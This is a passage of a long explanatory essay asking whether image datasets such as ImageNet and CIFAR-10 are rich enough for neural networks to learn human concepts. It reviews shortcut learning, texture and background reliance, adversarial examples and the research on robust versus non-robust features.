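# Whether image datasets are rich enough for neural networks to learn human concepts, and what adversarial examples show

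## Learning a concept from labelled images: the terms and the argument

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels, so nobody has to specify what a cat looks like. Such networks also name most new photographs of the same kind correctly. This doesn't show whether a network has learned the category the labellers had in mind or something else that gives the same answers on those photographs. The question became pressing when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate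 network give a wrong answer.

### How training works

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, which give the strengths of red, green and blue. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. AlexNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and passes them through eight layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it, and between layers the network sets negative results to zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

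The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training improves them by lowering a single number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ images, $y_i$ for its label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability the network gives that label. An image adds 1.6 to the sum if the network gives its correct label a probability of 0.2, but only 0.1 if that probability is 0.9. For each small batch of images (128 for AlexNet), the backpropagation algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards.

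Training uses the label only as a position in a list, so it would run exactly the same if "cow" were replaced with "class 345". The loss conveys which of these photographs show a cow, but nothing else that people know about cows.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Much of the research on the question uses two datasets, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images came from a far larger collection, where they were roughly labelled with the search terms used to find them. Students paid by the hour removed the images that did not fit. Their instructions were to reject line drawings but keep odd viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds and half-hidden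 objects, as long as they would naturally call the main object by the class name.

ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which come from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on only part of it, the 2012 contest set. That set has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

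ImageNet's makers found candidate images by querying several search engines with each category's synonyms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Dutch. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition of the category alongside the candidates and voted on whether each image contained the object. The makers kept only images with a convincing majority. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

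That error rate is very low, but it measures only whether each label is true of its picture. Workers who approved a picture of a whippet did not mark what made the dog a whippet, and nobody checked whether the whippet pictures as a set would teach the word to someone who didn't already know it.

### Features, concepts and shortcuts

The training distribution is the source, with its probabilities, from which the training images and labels come. For ImageNet that means, roughly, whatever the search engines returned and the voters approved. A predictive feature is any function of an image whose value correlates with the label on the training distribution. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a formal version for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ assigns a number to every image, on a scale with mean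 zero and variance one, and it is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

where $D$ is the training distribution. The definition is very permissive. How furry an image looks can count as a predictive feature, and so can the brightness of its top left corner, if that happens to go with the label.

The intended concept is the category that the people who wrote the labels had in mind, including how they would judge images outside the dataset. For example, CIFAR-10's "automobile" class covers sedans and SUVs, its "truck" class covers only big trucks, and according to Krizhevsky neither includes pickups. The dataset's makers therefore had a view about pickups, but no training image conveys it, and a network with ten possible answers has to assign a pickup to one of the ten classes.

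A shortcut is a feature that matches the label on the training distribution but departs from the intended concept on other images. The line between shortcuts and legitimate clues is not always sharp. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network might use the shape that defines a sweater, pleats and shoelaces (clues that people use too), a texture typical of sweaters (a good clue that people ignore), or a background peculiar to the dataset. Texture would work well on sweaters in general but would fail on a knitted cushion.

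A feature is represented if an observer can read it from the network's internal activity, and used if the network's answer depends on it. A network can represent a feature without using it, so Freiesleben credits part of a network with a concept only if that part responds to instances of the concept and removing or altering it changes the predictions accordingly. He cites experiments in which researchers removed units that seemed to stand for objects, and performance on the class concerned fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Finding a unit that responds to cows is therefore weak evidence about why the network answers "cow".

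### Two rules that fit the same photographs

A network may seem to recognise cows perfectly but fail when the cows are not on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made this example well known. To see why this happens, suppose a toy dataset has 500 photographs of cows on grass, labelled "cow", and 500 photographs with neither cows nor grass, labelled "no cow". A network might learn either of two rules from these photographs.

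| Photograph | In the training set? | Rule A: "cow" if an image contains a cow | Rule B: "cow" if an image contains grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Sofa in a living room | Yes | No cow | No cow |
| Cow in a barn | No | Cow | No cow |
| Empty meadow | No | No cow | Cow |

Both rules are right on all 1,000 training images, so the labels give no reason to choose between them. New test images from the same source do not help either. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) remarks of the same example that the grass rule passes that test but fails on cows at home. Freiesleben notes in a footnote that, in general, the loss determines the best answer only for images that have some probability under the training distribution. The cow in the barn has zero probability here, so the network's answer for it does not affect the loss.

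Real datasets do contain a few cows in barns, which weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the photographs show cows, and grass appears in 95% of the cow photographs and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that an animal is so blurred that its outline alone leaves the odds of a cow even. If outline and grass are otherwise independent, the probability of a cow is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%, when the animal is on grass, and 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or 6%, when it isn't. A network that minimises its loss should give grass this much weight. The inference is correct for the training distribution but will be misleading for photographs of cows indoors.

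### Adversarial examples

A cow in a barn is at least an unusual picture. The failures that Szegedy and colleagues found lie right beside ordinary ones. Let $f(x)$ now be the class that a network assigns to image $x$, and suppose that it is the correct class $y$. An adversarial example is an altered image $x + \delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

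The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of small numbers, one to add to each colour value in the image. The expression $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest, so $\varepsilon$ caps the change to each value. Experimenters pick an $\varepsilon$ small enough that the picture still plainly shows the same thing.

A common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, on a scale where 0 is none of a colour and 1 is the maximum. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. These changes are small, but every value in the image can change at once and independently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 options for each, so the limit allows roughly $10^{3780}$ different pictures, and an attacker needs to find only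 one that the network misclassifies.

Szegedy and colleagues did not fix $\varepsilon$ in advance. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would produce a label $l$ of their own choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of values in the image and $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute. They approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the label $l$, which is much like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. In this way they altered randomly chosen images until AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps.

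Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. More surprisingly, examples made for one network often fooled others, including networks trained on a separate half of the data. Digit classifiers' error rates on examples made for a different classifier ranged from 2% to 87%. The highest rates came from examples made for simple linear classifiers, which had needed larger perturbations to fool. Even so, there would be little reason for the errors to carry over if they were accidents of one set of weights, so their cause must lie in the data or in something the networks have in common. Theorists are still studying how general the weakness is, and the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives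 one recent answer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring images but fails on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution.

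The same paper proposes that the cause is many small changes adding up. A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Raising each input by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative increases the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ now stands for the average size of a weight. Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, this increase can be large if there are enough inputs. With AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, a change of one step in 255 would shift such a score by 590 times the average weight. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a one-step attack, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, which moves every pixel value in the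 direction that raises the loss $J$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, where people can still read the digits easily, one of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The argument, and the gap in it

These pieces combine into an argument about datasets:

1. Standard training rewards a network for predicting the labels on the training distribution, and for nothing else.
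2. Image datasets contain predictive features other than the intended concept.
3. Nothing in standard training favours the intended concept over those other features.
4. Adversarial examples show that networks use such features.
5. So image datasets are not rich enough for networks to learn human concepts from them, and richer datasets would bring the learned concepts closer to the human ones.

Dataset richness is the degree to which a dataset's contents rule out or penalize features that differ from the intended concept. A larger dataset isn't necessarily richer. If every image shows a cow in a meadow, the cow rule and the grass rule fit equally well, even after adding another million such images. Adding one image of a cow in a barn would make the cow rule fit better.

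The third premise, that training rewards prediction alone, is true of the loss but less true of the whole training procedure. AlexNet's engineers also trained it on cropped, mirrored and colour-shifted copies of each image under the original label, on the ground that a change of lighting does not change what an object is. In doing so, they added human knowledge about objects to the training. The loss itself does not favour the features people use. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. But two equally predictive features may not be equally easy to learn. According to the research that *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews, when several features would suffice, networks tend to learn the easier ones before those that make up the object, so they often favour different features from the ones people would choose.

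The fourth premise also claims more than adversarial examples show. They show that a network's answer depends on something people ignore, but not that this something predicts the label. On the linear account, the perturbation may just add up thousands of tiny effects that correspond to nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to fragile but predictive features, which they call non-robust, and they concede that other causes may contribute. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He suspects that part of the problem is how networks rank features, since a panda's shape should take priority even if some patch of its fur has a gibbon-like texture.

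The step from the premises to the conclusion is the weakest. Even if the first four premises are all true, they show only that this data and this kind of learner together produce the wrong features, not which of the two is at fault. Many rules fit the same dataset, and the learner's built-in preferences, or inductive biases (its architecture, starting weights and training procedure), select one of them. A learner that favoured animal outlines would arrive at the cow rule from the same 1,000 photographs, even though none of them shows a barn. Someone could therefore accept all four premises and conclude that the datasets are fine and the networks need redesigning. The linear explanation lends some support to that conclusion, and Goodfellow and colleagues report that a less linear family, radial basis function networks, resists adversarial examples better.

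Before anyone had published the adversarial images that were misclassified as ostriches, AlexNet's designers wrote that object recognition is so complex that the problem "cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet", and that the model needs prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. Their paper includes a rough measure of the shortfall. Each label is one of 1,000, so it supplies about 10 bits of constraint. The 1.2 million images therefore supply about 12 million bits, while the network has 60 million weights to set. On this view, a richer dataset and more prior knowledge are alternative ways to make up the shortfall.

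How well collecting more photographs works as a remedy depends on the feature. If the feature is grass, anyone can photograph a cow in a barn. But suppose every photograph of a cow contains a faint pixel pattern, with an amplitude of a few 255ths of the full brightness range, that photographs of other things lack. No ordinary photograph would count against that feature, however many people collected, and only an artificial image or a different learner could rule it out.

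## Predictive features in ordinary photographs that are not the intended concept

The grass and the faint pixel pattern were invented examples, but real photographs contain features of both kinds. Researchers find them by repainting an object's surface, cutting the object out or filtering away everything but the fine detail, and then measuring how a network's accuracy changes. Few of these edits are attacks, which search for a change that fools a particular network. The results test the second premise, that image datasets contain predictive features besides the intended concept, and the third, that nothing in standard training favours the concept over those features.

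### Texture and shape

AlexNet and many of its successors are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers commonly assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose shape and texture point to different classes. They used style transfer, which keeps the contours of one photograph but changes the pixels until the local patterns match those of another. They made 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 texture images. All four CNNs they tested had classified every source image correctly.

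Ten people and the four CNNs then sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN used in most of the experiments below. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Another group of people showed a substantial shape bias even when the experimenters told them to ignore shape and click on the texture.

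To find out whether the data or the network was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur in this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps its outline, but its fur takes on the painting's brushstrokes, so texture no longer predicts the label. They checked this with a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. The 70.0% is good evidence for the second premise, since a patch that small cannot hold the outline of an object that fills a 224-pixel image.

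Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data rather than the architecture. The new training set consisted of existing photographs repainted so that texture no longer predicted the class, and it was designed by people who already believed that texture should not count. The network had also trained on ordinary ImageNet first, so it did not learn from the repainted images alone. After training on the repainted images, its five best guesses included the right class for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, down from 92.9%. Training on repainted and ordinary images together, followed by more training on ordinary photographs, brought this to 93.3%, so attention to shape need not reduce accuracy.

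Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the diagnosis of texture bias. They point out that the transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between conflicting cues, because a network may follow the more conspicuous cue without needing it in a normal photograph.

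They therefore removed one cue at a time. To disturb shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid mostly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, with these results:

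| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

The tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, large enough to show fur but too small for most heads or wheels. A network that used only texture should still classify images well from these tiles, but ResNet-50 with basic training does not. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts.

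Their method has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates straight cuts that normal photographs don't have. They mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. The 16 broad categories may also make texture look less important than it is. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing left an average of 62% of the original accuracy, although shuffling still did more damage, leaving 24%.

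Newer evidence also suggests that the original test overstated the bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in the pictures from 2018. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When a range of CNNs could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither cue, and the shape bias excludes them. As a result, a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

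Kim and colleagues built cleaner images that each show only a shape or only a texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these, which means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, they took the shapes from classes such as clocks and hourglasses and the textures from other classes, such as strawberries and brain coral. Their score therefore measures how well a network recognises each cue alone. A network could recognise both equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict.

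CNNs use more than texture, but this doesn't show that they classify images as people do. With basic training, ResNet-50 relies on small pieces of an image much more than people do. Even an equal shape bias would not be enough to show that a network and a person share a concept. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recommend checking whether people and networks make mistakes on the same images. They judged networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects.

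The experiments also suggest that both the data and the learner matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial photographs and found that it depended strongly on texture, while on medical images it depended more on colour. The same architecture relied on whichever features were useful in each dataset. The two ResNet-50 rows in the table differ in the training recipe. The modern recipe, with more varied augmentation, stronger regularisation and a longer schedule, more than doubled the accuracy kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Part of that gain may be superficial, since some modern recipes blank out patches of the training images, which resembles the test.

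### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran an experiment similar to the one with the cow and the grass. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and fish, removed the object from each photograph, and trained networks on what remained. These networks classified about 40–50% of the untouched photographs correctly, against 11% for random guessing. Some versions blacked out the object, which left a hint of its size or outline, but networks did about as well when tiles of the background covered the gap.

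A network might not use a predictive background when the object is also present. To measure how much networks use backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and then onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes from the information in the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the drop was smaller, from 82.3% to 76.3%.

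In preliminary tests, Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that either the number of images or the finer division into classes explained the smaller drop with the larger dataset, and they left the cause open.

The researchers also had the network classify the foreground and background of each test image separately. For about 35% of the images, the network needed the background to give the right answer. Few backgrounds in the original photographs caused a mistake, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this dependence. In the one part of the study that resembles an attack, the researchers deliberately used misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's.

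Training on randomly swapped backgrounds greatly reduced the network's dependence on them. The retrained network was 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, hardly better than chance, and its accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 percentage points. It also became less accurate on the original photographs. Some of that loss was to be expected, because the new training removed a clue that helps on the training distribution. People also use context, as Xiao and colleagues note, so a network can reasonably use water to help identify a fish. It relies on the water too much if it misclassifies a fish on a kitchen table.

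### Detail too faint to notice

People can see textures and backgrounds, but photographs may also contain useful information that people overlook. To test this, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered images by frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad patches of light and colour, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels and make up its fine detail. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency waves, and heavy filtering of this kind leaves an ImageNet photograph looking almost blank.

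Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on such images, and the networks still reached about 50% accuracy. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The opposite filter turned photographs into simple globs of colour, and networks trained on those reached more than 30%. A photograph therefore contains several separate kinds of predictive information, and a classifier can do fairly well with only one of them.

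Networks that receive only fine detail have nothing else to use, so the experiment doesn't show that networks rely on invisible features, though it is sometimes read that way. Yin and colleagues could make the detail visible by stretching the contrast, so some of it may come from the same edges that people see in the full photograph.

A different test shows that normally trained networks can use fine detail. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain* gives eight CIFAR-10 images, including a frog, a ship and a cat, that a ResNet-18 classified correctly both whole and from the high-frequency part (the fine detail) alone, but wrongly from the low-frequency part. A person would probably find the low-frequency version much easier to recognize. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

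Yin and colleagues tested sensitivity more systematically by adding noise of one frequency at a time. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. This fits the idea that the network uses fine detail to classify images, but it also fits the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, which does not require the detail to be predictive.

### Why the easier feature can win

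So far the shortcuts have competed with concepts that were harder to read or only partly visible. A shortcut can win even when the concept predicts the label perfectly. To see how, return to the 500 photographs of cows on grass and the 500 with neither. Let $y = +1$ for "cow" and $y = -1$ for "no cow". Suppose that grass reaches the classifier as a signal $ay$ and the cow's outline as a weaker signal $by$, so that $a > b > 0$. A linear classifier adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

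$$s = w_1\,a\,y + w_2\,b\,y.$$

It answers "cow" if $s$ is positive. Let $p$ be the probability it gives the correct label. If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,(1-p)\,a, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,(1-p)\,b.$$

The weight on grass always grows $a/b$ times as fast as the weight on the outline, and the grass signal is also $a/b$ times as strong, so grass contributes $(a/b)^2$ times as much to the score. If the grass signal is three times as strong, grass contributes nine times as much. For a cow in a barn, the outline indicates a cow but the missing grass indicates the opposite, and the classifier outputs "no cow".

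More training on the same photographs doesn't correct this. The factor $1-p$ falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, so each update is then a fiftieth of its original size for a signal of the same strength. Because the network has already reduced the loss by using the grass, further updates do little to strengthen its use of the outline.

Deep networks are more complicated than this, but experiments show a similar effect. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images. Accuracy fell to chance when the digits were shuffled but hardly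 changed when the vehicles were. The networks had relied on the digit alone, although similar networks can learn to tell cars from trucks.

Which features are easy to learn depends partly on the network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, built artificial images in which they controlled how well features such as shape, colour and texture predicted the label. When two features predicted it equally well, the trained network mainly represented the one that a linear readout could already extract from the randomly initialised network. In some cases, an easier feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

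The third premise therefore needs rewording. Standard training isn't neutral between equally predictive features, since it favours those that are easy to learn with a given architecture and starting weights. This bias will sometimes help the network learn the intended concept. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, it would have produced the right rule if the digit had been the intended concept and the vehicle photographs the shortcut.

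### Represented but not used

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests whether a network that fails on an object in an unusual setting, such as a cow in a barn, never learned what the object looks like. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A normally trained network does very well on the usual combinations and much worse on the unusual ones.

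The researchers retrained only the last layer of such a network, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They used a small set of images with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from roughly 75% to more than 90%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information to tell the birds apart. The original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

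A similar pattern appears for shape. Burgert and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that the deeper layers of CNNs contain shape features, but that the networks do not consistently use them to classify images.

The original Waterbirds training set was rich enough for the network to represent, or at least preserve, the difference between the two kinds of bird, but not rich enough to make the network use that difference reliably. A network's failure on unusual images is therefore evidence that it doesn't use the concept reliably, but doesn't by itself show that the network lacks the concept.

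The repair has limits. The network had trained on ImageNet before it saw Waterbirds, so it already had many of its bird features. Someone also had to know that the background was the shortcut before they could build the balanced set. And a linear readout that separates two groups of birds on two kinds of background captures only a small part of what people mean by "waterbird". It may not work for birds in flight, drawings or a duck in a bathtub.

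This result seems to conflict with the one for digits and vehicles, where the networks appeared to ignore half of every image. One difference is that the digit always predicted the label, whereas 5% of the Waterbirds photographs have a background that doesn't match the bird. If a network relies on water and gives a waterbird on land a probability of only 0.1 of being a waterbird, the factor $1-p$ is 0.9, and training on that photograph keeps pushing the network towards using the bird itself. A few exceptions may be enough for a network to represent the concept, but not enough to make it the deciding feature.

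### Labels that don't match the picture

All these experiments rely on the labels correctly recording the intended concept. Most ImageNet labels name an object that is in the picture, but that object may not be the main one, or another of the 1,000 classes may fit better. Nobody asked the workers who confirmed the labels to check for either problem.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people those further questions in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They found that about a fifth of the images contained objects from more than one ImageNet class. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which each have their own class. Its label depends largely on which search turned up the photograph.

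A network that has learned exactly what people mean by "monitor" and "keyboard" still can't predict from those concepts alone which label a photograph of both will have. If pictures labeled "keyboard" tend to be close-ups or to have plainer backgrounds, the network can lower its loss by also using the framing or the background. Training then favors using these shortcuts along with the concepts over using the concepts alone.

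Some pairs of classes make it almost unavoidable that a network will learn unintended features. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and few people could explain how pictures of the two should differ. A network that separates them better than chance has learned something about the dataset that isn't part of either word's ordinary meaning.

In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the ImageNet validation images and allowed several labels per image. Recent improvements in accuracy were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. Part of the apparent progress therefore probably came from models getting better at predicting quirks of the original labelling procedure.

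The same study also found that the best networks predicted the new human judgements more accurately than the original ImageNet labels did. The comparison may have favoured the networks, because networks had helped to propose the candidate labels. Even so, a network can average over the mistakes in a million labels, so its answers can be closer to what people say is in a picture than the labels it learned from.

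## Robust and non-robust features: the 2019 experiments and their critics

The fourth premise is that adversarial examples show networks using predictive features other than the intended concept. Sensitivity to faint detail is not enough to establish this, because a network can be sensitive to detail that predicts nothing. The premise's main support comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because they respond to features that also predict the labels of new photographs. To test this, they built new training sets from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person.

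### The definitions

As before, a feature $f$ is useful, or $\rho$-useful, if its correlation with the label $y=\pm 1$ on the training distribution $D$ is at least some $\rho > 0$. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

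Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations an attacker may add to $x$, and $\inf$ denotes the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes. People choose this set, usually so that the changes are too small to notice. The ordinary training loss doesn't include $\Delta$, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could reverse a feature.

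### Ten thousand weak clues

A feature can be both very accurate and very fragile if it combines many weak clues. Suppose an image supplies $d = 10{,}000$ independent measurements, each normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1. A single measurement is nearly worthless. Its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.03)$, or 51.2%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The average of all the measurements is much better:

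$$\bar{x}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0.03y,\ \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right).$$

The average of the measurements has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label $y$ with probability $\Phi(3)$, about 99.9%. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.06 against the label, the mean becomes $-0.03y$ and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, about 0.1%.

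The shift is only 6% of a measurement's standard deviation, so no single measurement looks unusual. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, moving the average by only about 0.0006. This is why random noise can do much less damage than a far fainter adversarial perturbation.

A single measurement with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1/3 is also right 99.9% of the time, and a shift of 0.06 lowers that only to 99.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images gives no reason to prefer this measurement to the average of the weak measurements.

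Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

The term $\lVert a\rVert_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the weighted sum, and $\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma$ is the sum's typical size on real images. For the 10,000 measurements, the attack changes the correlation with the label from 0.95 to $0.95 - 0.06/0.0316 = -0.95$.

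Goh credits earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues with the idea of combining weak features, and he looked for an example in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. None of the basic linear features he examined was both fragile and highly useful, but he got a feature that was both by adding the fragile ones together.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, the small changes that add up need not correspond to anything in the data. In the example above, by contrast, each measurement provides real evidence about the label, and the attacker reverses that evidence. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment must check whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the classes.

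### A dataset without the fragile features

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a more robust network. Nobody knows how to edit them directly, so Ilyas and colleagues made the images using another network. They had trained that network on the worst perturbed version of each image, so it already relied mostly on robust features.

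Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers in this network's last layer before the class scores. For each training image $x$, the researchers picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2.$$

They gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of $x$. Because they had chosen the starting image at random, anything in it that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. Fragile patterns may remain in the image, but they no longer help to predict the label.

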